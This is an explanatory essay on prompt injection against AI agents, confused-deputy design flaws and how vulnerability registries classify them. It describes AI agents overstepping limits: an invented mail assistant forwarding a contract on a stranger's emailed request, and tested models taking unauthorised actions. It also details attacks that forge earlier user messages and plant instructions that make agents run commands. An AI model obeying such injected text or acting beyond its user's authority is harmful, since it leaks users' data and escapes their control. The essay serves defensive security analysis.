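# When an AI agent's intended behaviour is the security flaw, and who must redesign it

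## What it means for a feature to be the vulnerability

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use to do harm. Most vulnerabilities are programming mistakes, such as a missing or broken check. A business-logic flaw lets someone cause harm by using a product's legitimate functions in an order, amount or combination its designers did not guard against. Researchers have written about such flaws in web shops and online games since at least 2006. AI products that read mail and operate other software on a person's behalf now have a similar problem, but it is much less clear how to fix it.

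### A coupon that works too often

Suppose an online shop sells a jacket for $100 and offers a coupon for 20% off. The shop intends each customer to use the coupon once, but its checkout page accepts the code any number of times and takes 20% off the current total each time. The first entry lowers the price to $80, the second to $64 and the third to $51.20. After n entries the price is $100 × 0.8ⁿ, so ten entries lower it to $10.74. If the shop paid $60 for the jacket, it loses money on the sale if a customer enters the code three or more times.

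Nothing malfunctioned. The arithmetic was right every time, the coupon was genuine, and the customer used only the box that the shop provided. OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability*, a reference page from a non-profit that publishes guidance on securing web software, distinguishes such problems from most security problems, which come from a broken or missing control, such as a faulty password check. Business-logic problems are ways of using an application's "legitimate processing flow" to bad effect. The page gives the example of a seller that hands over the product before verifying the payment.

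A buffer overflow, one of the oldest coding errors, is a useful comparison. A program sets aside memory for, say, a sixteen-character name, then copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. Someone who submits two hundred characters overwrites the neighbouring memory and, with enough care, can fill it with commands that the computer then runs. An engineer who knows nothing about the business can see from the code that this is wrong. Nobody ever wants this behaviour, and a length check removes it without affecting honest users.

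The coupon code gives an engineer no such sign, because the same code would be correct in shops that let customers stack discounts on purpose. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE, the non-profit's public catalogue of weakness types), describes the whole category as weaknesses that can be told from legitimate behaviour only by someone who knows the rules of the business, because the operations "do not produce clear errors or undefined behavior at the code level". That also makes the flaws hard to detect automatically. OWASP's *Testing for business logic* goes further and calls automation impossible, though that may change now that a language model can read both a shop's code and its terms and conditions.

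MITRE records a debate over whether business-logic problems are a new concept or only variations on familiar ones, such as poor access control or steps taken out of order. The coupon flaw already fits fairly well under MITRE's *CWE-837*, which covers products that fail to enforce a limit of one action per person. Its listed cases include a ticket site where a user could lock the same seat more than once and a library system that let someone check out one e-book repeatedly. The coupon flaw also takes little work to fix. G5 Cybersecurity, in its copy of OWASP's testing guide, recommends cancelling the coupon in the shop's database after use or counting uses per customer. Once someone has stated the intended rule, a computer can enforce it exactly, and other customers can still use the coupon.

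### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An agent is a product in which a language model reads material and also takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain list the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. People typically give an agent a loosely specified goal and don't supervise each step.

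A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or change something outside itself. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, each tool has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. A mail tool's inputs might be a recipient, subject, body and attachment. The software around the model supplies these details along with the user's request. When the model outputs a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. This repeats until the task is finished.

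MCP's designers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can call them automatically based on the user's prompts and the surrounding context. The agent's next action therefore depends on the text in the model's context, some of which came from outside through the tools themselves.

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. In his example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The model follows the line as an instruction when it should have assessed it as data. David C explains that a model has no built-in boundary between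 data and instructions, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything that came before.

The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system, so the attack is indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the product as its user. Nearly all the trouble with agents comes from indirect attacks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines an attack as indirect when an instruction in outside content influences the agent even though its source has no legitimate authority to direct the system. The attack involves three parties: a user with an ordinary task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults along the way. The attacker needs to control only the outside source and need not be present when the agent reads it.

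### The mail assistant

Consider a mail assistant, of the kind now common in office software, with tools to read the user's inbox, search the user's files, and send mail from the user's account. The vendor advertises all three.

The user tells the assistant to go through the new messages and deal with whatever it can. In one, a stranger asks for the firm's contract with its largest supplier to be forwarded to an outside address.

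1. It reads the stranger's message, because the user asked it to read the new mail.
2. It treats the request in the message as one of the things to deal with. Picking out requests from a full inbox is a large part of what the product is for.
3. It searches the user's files and finds the contract. The user has every right to open that file, and the assistant works with the user's access.
4. It attaches the contract to a reply and sends it. The mail server registers an ordinary message from the account's owner.

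The assistant wrongly used the user's authority on behalf of the stranger, who lacked it. Security researchers call this pattern a confused deputy. The stranger stole no password, sent no malformed data and never touched the user's computer. The same four steps would have been good service if the request had come from the user's business partner.

As in the coupon case, the functions involved are all permitted. The shop's customer abused one by using it too often, while the stranger gets the assistant to run three in a harmful combination. But the shop could add its missing rule to a database in an afternoon. The assistant's missing rule is something like "act only on requests from people entitled to make them", and no database records which senders in a morning's mail are entitled to what they request.

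*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents that also uses an email assistant as its example, points out that restricting an agent's tools does nothing when the attacker's task needs the same tools as the user's. If the user had asked only for a summary, the product could have disabled sending during that task. But this user wanted replies to messages, which requires sending them.

The example is invented, but the attempt is plausible. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

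### The ordinary life of a security report

A researcher who notices what the assistant will do and wants it fixed can follow an established process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, which has long helped researchers and companies through the process, divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Usually, a finder discovers the weakness and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that supplies the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix, ideally a patch. The parties then publish an advisory describing the problem and the remedy, and the organisations that run the product install the fix. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* calls those organisations deployers and notes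 that one body often plays several parts. A cloud company that runs its own software is both vendor and deployer, as are many firms that sell agents as an online service.

Most disclosed vulnerabilities also get a CVE ID, the public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track them. Many vendors can assign these IDs themselves, and CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* advises finders to ask such a vendor first. If the vendor cannot assign an ID and will not request one, MITRE accepts a request from the finder, provided the claim is unique and valid under the assignment rules.

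Vendors are getting less time to fix a flaw between its private report and its publication. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, had allowed vendors 90 days for a fix plus 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting, whether or not a fix exists. The period drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. She argues that language models have made attackers much more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027.

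These timetables suit a missing length check better than a design that needs rethinking. Anthropic concedes that flaws requiring a change to a specification cannot always be resolved in 30 or 45 days, and in those cases it will agree a schedule with the vendor. Project Zero is stricter. It has dropped most of its special cases, though it will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

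The report about the mail assistant could run into trouble before any deadline. An analyst who tries to reproduce the problem may see the assistant ignore the stranger's message on one attempt and obey it on the next, since, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, an agent can act differently on prompts that look identical. Even if the analyst does reproduce it, each tool did what it was built to do. The inbox tool read mail, the search found a file, and the mail tool sent a message. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, a public log of the team's reports, has three labels for a closed case: "Fixed", "Working as Intended" and "Won't Fix". A vendor that chooses "Working as Intended" here is describing its product accurately, and it has nothing to patch and little reason to publish an advisory or assign an identifier.

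### The parties who could change it

Even a vendor that accepts the report may think someone else should make the repair. At least five parties influence what the assistant does with the stranger's message.

| Party | What it controls | A change it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training of the language model | Train the model to give less weight to requests that arrive inside mail |
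| Protocol maintainer | The standard by which agents and tools communicate | Require a confirmation step that the standard now only recommends |
| Product builder | The assistant's tools, and the actions that need approval | Show the user each outgoing attachment and its recipient before sending |
| Deployer | The accounts and files it connects to the assistant | Keep contracts out of the folders the assistant can search |
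| User | The request, and any approvals | Ask for a summary and send the replies in person |

One company may fill several of these rows. When separate organisations fill them, the finder has to guess where to send the report, and whoever receives it can say another organisation is responsible. MCP's draft specification shows how easily a safeguard can be missed when responsibility is split this way. Under the draft, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and applications should show users a tool's inputs before the call goes out, to avoid leaking data. These recommendations address nearly the same risk as the stranger's message. But in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement, and the protocol leaves the design of the user's side to whoever builds the application, so a builder can leave out the confirmation and still follow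 the standard.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise divide the work, addressing their advice on design mainly to developers and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and the organisations that run agents. The advice is sensible, but it does not settle who must act when each party has done roughly what its own part of the system required.

Someone reporting the mail assistant's behaviour therefore needs to know whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, whose design must change. On the first question, the vendor can say that the assistant worked as advertised. The finder can answer that a product that lets any stranger give it orders is missing a control, which by OWASP's own division would make this an ordinary security problem. Courts have long asked the makers of physical products a version of the second question, under the law of design defects and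 foreseeable misuse. For the mail assistant, there are five candidates for who must make the change.

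## Why the weakness lies in the design and not in a line of code

The confused deputy got its name from a 1970s accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records.

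1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, and it could.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considered the obvious patches and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In Hardy's view, the code that wrote the output was correct when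 it was written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission, although the code itself had not changed.

He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. It should have written the statistics on Tymshare's authority and the debugging output on the customer's. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, and the operating system accepted whichever authority would let the request through. More generally, according to GNU's *confused deputy*, a one-paragraph reference page, the problem can arise when a system separates designation (saying which thing you mean) from authorization (being allowed to use it).

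Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Switching to capabilities meant rebuilding the operating system's whole permission scheme.

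In the mail assistant's case, the stranger's message plays the role of the file name. It specifies a contract and a recipient, while the permission to open the contract and send it comes from the user. But according to *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after reading web pages, the doubt in the older cases is about whom the deputy is serving, while in the agent's case it is about what the principal intended. The mail assistant has only one principal, the user, who did ask it to deal with the requests in the inbox.

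### How databases solved a similar problem

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a shop looks up orders with a command such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ann'`, pasting in whatever name the visitor types. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries are a complete remedy for it. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before filling the blank, so it searches for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

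A language model has no equivalent of the blank. In his essay for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the usual defences try to add the missing separation on top of the model. He agrees that putting labels around outside text makes attacks harder. But the labels are text too, and an attacker can fake them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers did SQL injection.

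He therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Tymshare did. He thinks they should assume that someone will sometimes confuse a language model, and use ordinary software to limit what it can then do. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. He also points out that SQL injection did not end quickly once there was a remedy. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, and safer defaults spread only after years of breaches.

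Later official advice has moved further towards limits outside the model. In joint guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, still recommended filters for injected prompts and a clear ranking of instructions, but expected these input controls to mitigate many risks only partially. They also told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can be bypassed or prove insufficient in higher-risk settings.

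### A fallible model inside a safe system

There is fairly good theoretical support for the claim that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, but this doesn't establish that nobody can make a product built on a model safe. That broader claim needs its own argument, because a product's safety also depends on everything around the model.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the first claim. A model converts all text into lists of numbers, by the same procedure whatever the source. Imagine someone who sees only those numbers and must guess whether they came from a trusted instruction or from outside text. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

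½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The authors add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker has endless ways of encoding the same request, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

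This proves less than it may seem to. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "the" gets the same numbers in an instruction as in an email. The authors assume an overlap deeper in the model, where the numbers also reflect context. Their measurements from one small model are consistent with that assumption but use a different measure of distance. Their formal definition of security also forbids only changes in behaviour that depend on how a text is encoded. A stranger's plainly worded request for a contract need not violate it, because the request works through its meaning. A system without a guarantee can also still have a low failure rate. Both models in the authors' small test refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques.

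The theorem does not apply when something outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. That proof also has a limit, because it does not cover systems that can reject a prompt or send it elsewhere.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes what an outside check would do. Most agent software controls which tools an agent has, but it may not control whether a particular call, with its particular details, is allowed. For example, if an agent can change the bank account into which a merchant gets paid, injected text can make the model propose the attacker's account number. The text cannot alter a list of verified accounts that the operator keeps outside the model's influence,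 so a simple program that compares the proposed account with the list will block the change. The check works regardless of why the model proposed the account, so it would also stop the same call from a model that someone had sabotaged during training.

The mail assistant is harder to protect this way, because the user has no list of everyone who may ask for a contract. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) think that cases like this undermine the idea of separating instructions from data. Their example is an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. The problem is that the approval may not be real, not that the email contains an instruction. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

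Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this with two situations that look the same to the agent, one with a genuine approval and one with a forgery. Since the agent has the same evidence in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both, so it carries out a fraction p of the forgeries and blocks a fraction 1 − p of the genuine requests. An agent that acts on 10% of such emails, for example, blocks 90% of the legitimate ones. The agent can avoid this trade-off only by getting better evidence, such as a cryptographic signature or the user's answer to a question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that such a pair of situations exists in every product, since that depends on what the agent can verify.

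So the second claim, as people usually put it, is too strong. A builder can rule out a particular harm by taking the decision away from the model, though this may make the product less useful.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a rule of thumb for finding the dangerous designs. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of these:

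- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

An attacker can then write text that leads the agent to fetch the data and send it off. Each feature is common and useful, and a reviewer who examined the tools one at a time could approve them all. Willison cites a real connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three features in a single tool. It could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes where others could see them.

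The mail assistant meets all three conditions: it can read the user's private inbox and files, it reads mail from any stranger who has the address, and it can send mail. Removing any one of these would stop this theft but make the assistant less useful. It couldn't reply to anyone if it couldn't send mail, and without access to files it couldn't help a partner who really does need the contract. If it read only mail from known contacts, it would miss new customers, and an attacker who had taken over a contact's account could still reach it.

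Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, worked out a less drastic rule, which David C recommends. Under it, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule resembles Tymshare's command for choosing an authority. After opening the stranger's message, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not search the user's files. The rule would also block an honest supplier's request for the same contract until the user stepped in.

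Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this type that he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That is some evidence that the weakness lies in the combination. He is less hopeful about people who connect tools from different sources themselves, because no single vendor sees the combination. His list also applies only to data theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without sending out any secrets.

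### Whether a better model would be enough

One could object that this weakness is temporary. A good human assistant can read strangers' letters without sending them contracts, and models are getting better at this. In a test of 27 models reported by Mellafe Zuvic, the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. Pant and colleagues themselves mention a newer architecture, ASIDE, that marks instructions and data differently, starting from the model's first layer. Their theorem would not cover a model that kept those marks intact.

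Low failure rates against ordinary attacks can be misleading, however. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked only for reading tasks. With a fixed set of emails, the assistant wrongly sent a message less than 1% of the time. A second model, which could see the assistant's standing instructions, then revised the emails over up to 15 rounds, with three independent attempts at each of 150 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer, stronger models may resist these emails, but they would still have to judge whether a quoted message is genuine, often from the email alone.

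A second reply to the objection is that the weakness would remain even if the model never mistook data for an instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks the company's agent to show all staff salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent answers, it leaks the salaries while following its own user's request, with no injected text involved. The remedy is to have the agent act with the employee's permissions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) connects such cases to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Tymshare's compiler had the same kind of flaw, although it contained no language model and followed its code exactly.

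This second reply works better for the salary database than for the mail assistant. The mail assistant has no more access than its user, so limiting it to the user's permissions would change nothing. Its authority is too broad only when it acts on the stranger's request. A model that always recognised such requests would prevent the leak, so a better model is a real alternative to redesigning the mail assistant, if anyone can show that it is reliable enough.

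### What theory can say about fault

Hardy asks who was to blame but gives only a partial answer. He says the code that wrote the debugging output was not at fault and traces the loss to the compiler's extra permission. He didn't need to divide the blame further, because Tymshare had modified the compiler, given it the permission and stored the bills beside it.

Agents rarely have such a simple history. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three agent-building kits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a builder choose which tools or actions an agent gets. By default, none of them checks the details of each call against a policy and refuses the call when in doubt. He treats this as a documented design choice that leaves the check to whoever builds the product, and he does not claim that any of the kits deserves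 a CVE ID. He explains why the missing check matters, but whether the kit's maker or the product's builder should have supplied it is a question of responsibility that can't be answered from the code.

Theory also cannot supply the facts on which a finding of fault would usually depend, such as how often attackers succeed, what users would give up with a safer design, and what the vendor knew when it released the product. A vendor can cite the impossibility results to explain why it has no complete fix for the model. The person who reported the flaw can reply that a vendor who knew this had all the more reason to limit what the model could do with the user's files.

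## How vulnerability registries classify abuse of a feature

The security profession has written rules on what counts as a flaw, and they bear on a vendor's decision to close the report about the mail assistant as "Working as Intended". Most of those rules belong to two public registries, MITRE's CWE catalogue of weakness types and the CVE list of individual vulnerabilities. Neither has the force of law. But minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that people from Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom sit on the board that approves the CVE rules, so those rules are decent evidence of what vendors themselves accept as a flaw.

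### The closest entries in the catalogues

Several established entries each describe part of what the mail assistant did. Cisco explains that one of them, CWE-1426, covers the failure to properly validate a model's output. Another is in CAPEC, MITRE's separate catalogue of attack techniques, and a third is "insecure design", a heading in the OWASP Top Ten list of the main risks to web applications.

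| Entry | What it covers | Where it falls short for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-840, business logic errors | Harmful uses of an application's legitimate operations | It is only a heading that gathers other entries |
| CWE-841, workflow enforcement | A product that lets someone skip steps or take them out of order | The assistant read, searched and sent in a normal order |
| CWE-441, confused deputy | A product that passes on a request without preserving its original source | Knowing that a stranger wrote the message does not settle what the stranger may have |
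| CWE-1427, prompt injection | A prompt built so that the model cannot tell outside input from the developer's directives | The stranger's request can succeed even if the model knows it came from outside |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated AI output | A product that acts on a model's output without proper checks | The call to send the contract is well formed, so a check needs a rule about recipients |
| CAPEC-210, abuse of existing functionality | An attacker who turns a product's functions to an unintended end | It describes the attack and leaves open what is wrong with the product |
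| OWASP, insecure design | A control that the designers never specified, which good coding cannot supply | It does not identify the missing control |

CWE-441 best describes the incident because the mail server treats the stranger's request as a message from the user. Broad headings such as CWE-840 arguably fit the cause better, but MITRE does not allow actual vulnerabilities to be classified under them. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, which sorts weaknesses under a 2025 draft of OWASP's list, has the same restriction. A finder who thinks the whole design is wrong must therefore pick a narrower entry.

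### What the prompt injection entry assumes

MITRE added *CWE-1427* in November 2024, after Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it. MITRE classifies it under command injection, the family of flaws in which a program lets outside text become part of a command. That classification suggests the familiar repair of cleaning the input first, which MITRE rates "High" for effectiveness.

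The entry's first example shows when that rating makes sense. A user types in the numbers of two CWE entries, and a program has a chatbot explain the difference between them. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem about a parrot, and the chatbot writes one. The suggested fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because the program doesn't need any other text. The same fix wouldn't work for the mail assistant, which has to accept whatever people write in emails.

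In a second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its standing instructions, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE first proposes adding an instruction to refuse such requests, which it says leaves the risk "significantly mitigated". It then suggests redesigning the agent so that its instructions contain no secret. Only the redesign would protect the token from an attacker who found a way around the refusal.

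MITRE doubts that the entry covers cases like the mail assistant. In a note for people who classify vulnerabilities, it warns that when a prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", the root cause might be a different weakness, but it does not say which one.

### The 29 records

By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, according to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. An older copy of the list, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, had 19, the newest dated 13 October. By comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) counts 48,171 CVEs of all kinds for 2025.

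The figure of 29 is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. At least one record probably doesn't belong, because vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes it as a flaw in a Johnson Controls program that can load an attacker's file in place of the real one. Whoever filed it may have meant CWE-427, the entry on unsafe search paths. Other cases are likely missing, because someone who reports that injected text made an agent run code can file it under code execution instead, and flaws without a CVE ID don't appear.

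The individual records are more informative because some concern features that worked as designed. Before version 1.71.0, Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools, automatically loaded prompt templates from the folder a user opened, and these could override the agent's own instructions. An attacker could put such templates in a project and wait for someone to open it. In the record, which GCVE reproduces, the vulnerability is the automatic loading.

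The agent Vibe-Trading is closer to the mail assistant. It read documents and web pages, and it had tools that ran commands on its host computer with full administrative rights. An attacker could plant instructions in a page and have the agent run them. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the ID, said the tools passed on the model's commands with "no allow-list or approval step" and scored the severity at 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck described another agent, LangAlpha, in nearly the same way.

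Amazon's record for its Strands Agents Tools describes an approval step before running code that a crafted prompt could bypass. This is easy to recognise as a flaw because a control existed and failed. In the Vibe-Trading record, VulnCheck also counted the absence of a control as a flaw. These are one company's decisions, and running commands as an administrator is more dangerous than sending mail, but they show that an agent can get a CVE ID for indirect injection even when all its tools work.

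### A policy that nobody wrote down

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern these decisions. Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August. A CNA is an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope.

The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It adds that a vulnerability consists of conditions or behaviours that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters most for features, because it means a vendor cannot dismiss a report merely by showing that no written policy forbids what happened. For example, a customer who uses a coupon twice can violate a shop's policy even if the shop never published a one-use rule. The program leaves open whose expectations make up an implicit policy and lists this among the questions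 that call for a CNA's judgment.

Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem*, an article for the security company Zafran, that prompt injection cases typically get no CVE ID because they concern a system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that someone can patch. Many vendors may reason this way, but the written rules give it little support. The definition of a vulnerability includes behaviours, and CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. Under rule 4.2.3, they must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence is one of the listed examples.

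### Defaults, filters and changing attitudes

Many features are harmful only because they are on by default. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly if a setting enables direct exploitation or leads to surprising security behaviour. However, a CNA may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. CNAs should also not treat a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults as a vulnerability.

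If the vendor shipped the mail assistant to send without asking by default, the rule favours assigning an ID. If the vendor included a confirmation step and the deployer knowingly turned it off, the rule favours attributing the problem to the deployer's choice. The exception for documented defaults could also let a vendor avoid an ID by describing a danger in its manual without removing it. But the danger must also be widely known, so a warning that few customers read would not be enough.

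Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability. This would apply if the vendor had added a detector for injected instructions and the stranger's message got past it. The rule makes sense for spam filters and virus scanners, which miss things every day. Without it, each newly worded message could get its own ID.

The rule has an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and CNAs could reasonably disagree about whether it applies here. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attack on an email assistant nearly always worked, but it relied on repeated revision. Either way, the rule excludes only the bypass, not flaws in the system behind the detector. If the detector is all that stops a stranger from reaching the user's files, the finder can report the missing permission check instead.

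A feature can also become a vulnerability without anybody changing it. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when technology or attitudes change. One of the program's examples is the use of plain-text protocols, which send data unencrypted and were once acceptable. A vendor therefore can't rely entirely on the defence that everyone built assistants that way when it released its own. The rule's wording is only "MAY", however, so a CNA can wait for attitudes to settle without breaking it.

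### The vendor decides first

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, has the right of first refusal on assigning each CVE ID. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public.

If a vendor decides that a privately reported flaw is not a vulnerability, the finder can only use the program's dispute process. Once the flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or stays silent, a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. This gives a finder whose private report has failed a procedural reason to publish, which seems an awkward incentive when the vendor has not changed the product.

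The rules also limit the vendor's discretion. CNAs should generally accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule covers a finding that none exists. Vendors' own published rules on which reports they accept must not prevent them from following the program's rules.

Two further rules favour the finder. Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should publish a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or a risk assessment by anyone other than the CNA or vendor. This is especially relevant to design flaws, because when the vendor has no patch, the deployer needs to know about the problem to decide whether to keep contracts where the assistant can find them. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like"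 issue.

*CNAs and CVE Counting*, an undated page from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that a design flaw that violates its governing security policy gets no CVE ID. Read literally, this excludes much of what the current definition includes. The page deserves little weight on this point because NVD, by its own account, analyses vulnerabilities after a CNA has assigned the IDs. The page also uses terms such as "Sub-CNA" that do not appear in the current assignment rules, and it excludes flaws in services that a vendor hosts and fully controls, although CNAs may no longer refuse an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud. But the page is still on a government website, and a vendor that wants to refuse an ID could cite it.

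### One identifier or thirty

Rule 4.2.14 comes closest to assigning a flaw to a party. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification, the CNA must determine whether that functionality or specification can be used securely.

- If there is a secure way, the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation.
- If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single ID.
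- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign a different ID to each known vulnerable implementation.

Suppose thirty mail assistants follow the same protocol and all of them forward contracts to strangers. If their builders could have followed the protocol safely, each product gets its own record, and each builder has something to fix. If nobody could have, one record covers the problem, and the obvious thing to fix is the protocol.

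One can infer from the rule that the single ID belongs to the specification, because a problem that no implementer could avoid comes from what they all share. The rule does not state this explicitly. A record can also list several affected products, so a single ID does not necessarily clear the thirty builders.

In older technologies, a flaw can belong to one product or to the technology it uses. An online shop open to SQL injection could have used parameterised queries, so the flaw belongs to the shop's software. CVE-2004-2761, which the CVE program cites as an example of ageing cryptography, concerns the MD5 algorithm itself.

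For agents, the answer depends on what counts as a secure way to use a language model. A builder can make the assistant show the user each attachment and its recipient before sending. If that is secure enough, each assistant without this step gets its own ID. A builder could object that users approve such requests without reading them, or that an assistant that keeps asking is no longer the product people wanted. Rule 4.2.14 contains no test of usefulness or cost, so a CNA has to decide how much of a product's purpose a builder can give up before the secure way no longer counts as a way to use the model. The same difficulty arises for MCP, which many separate products implement.

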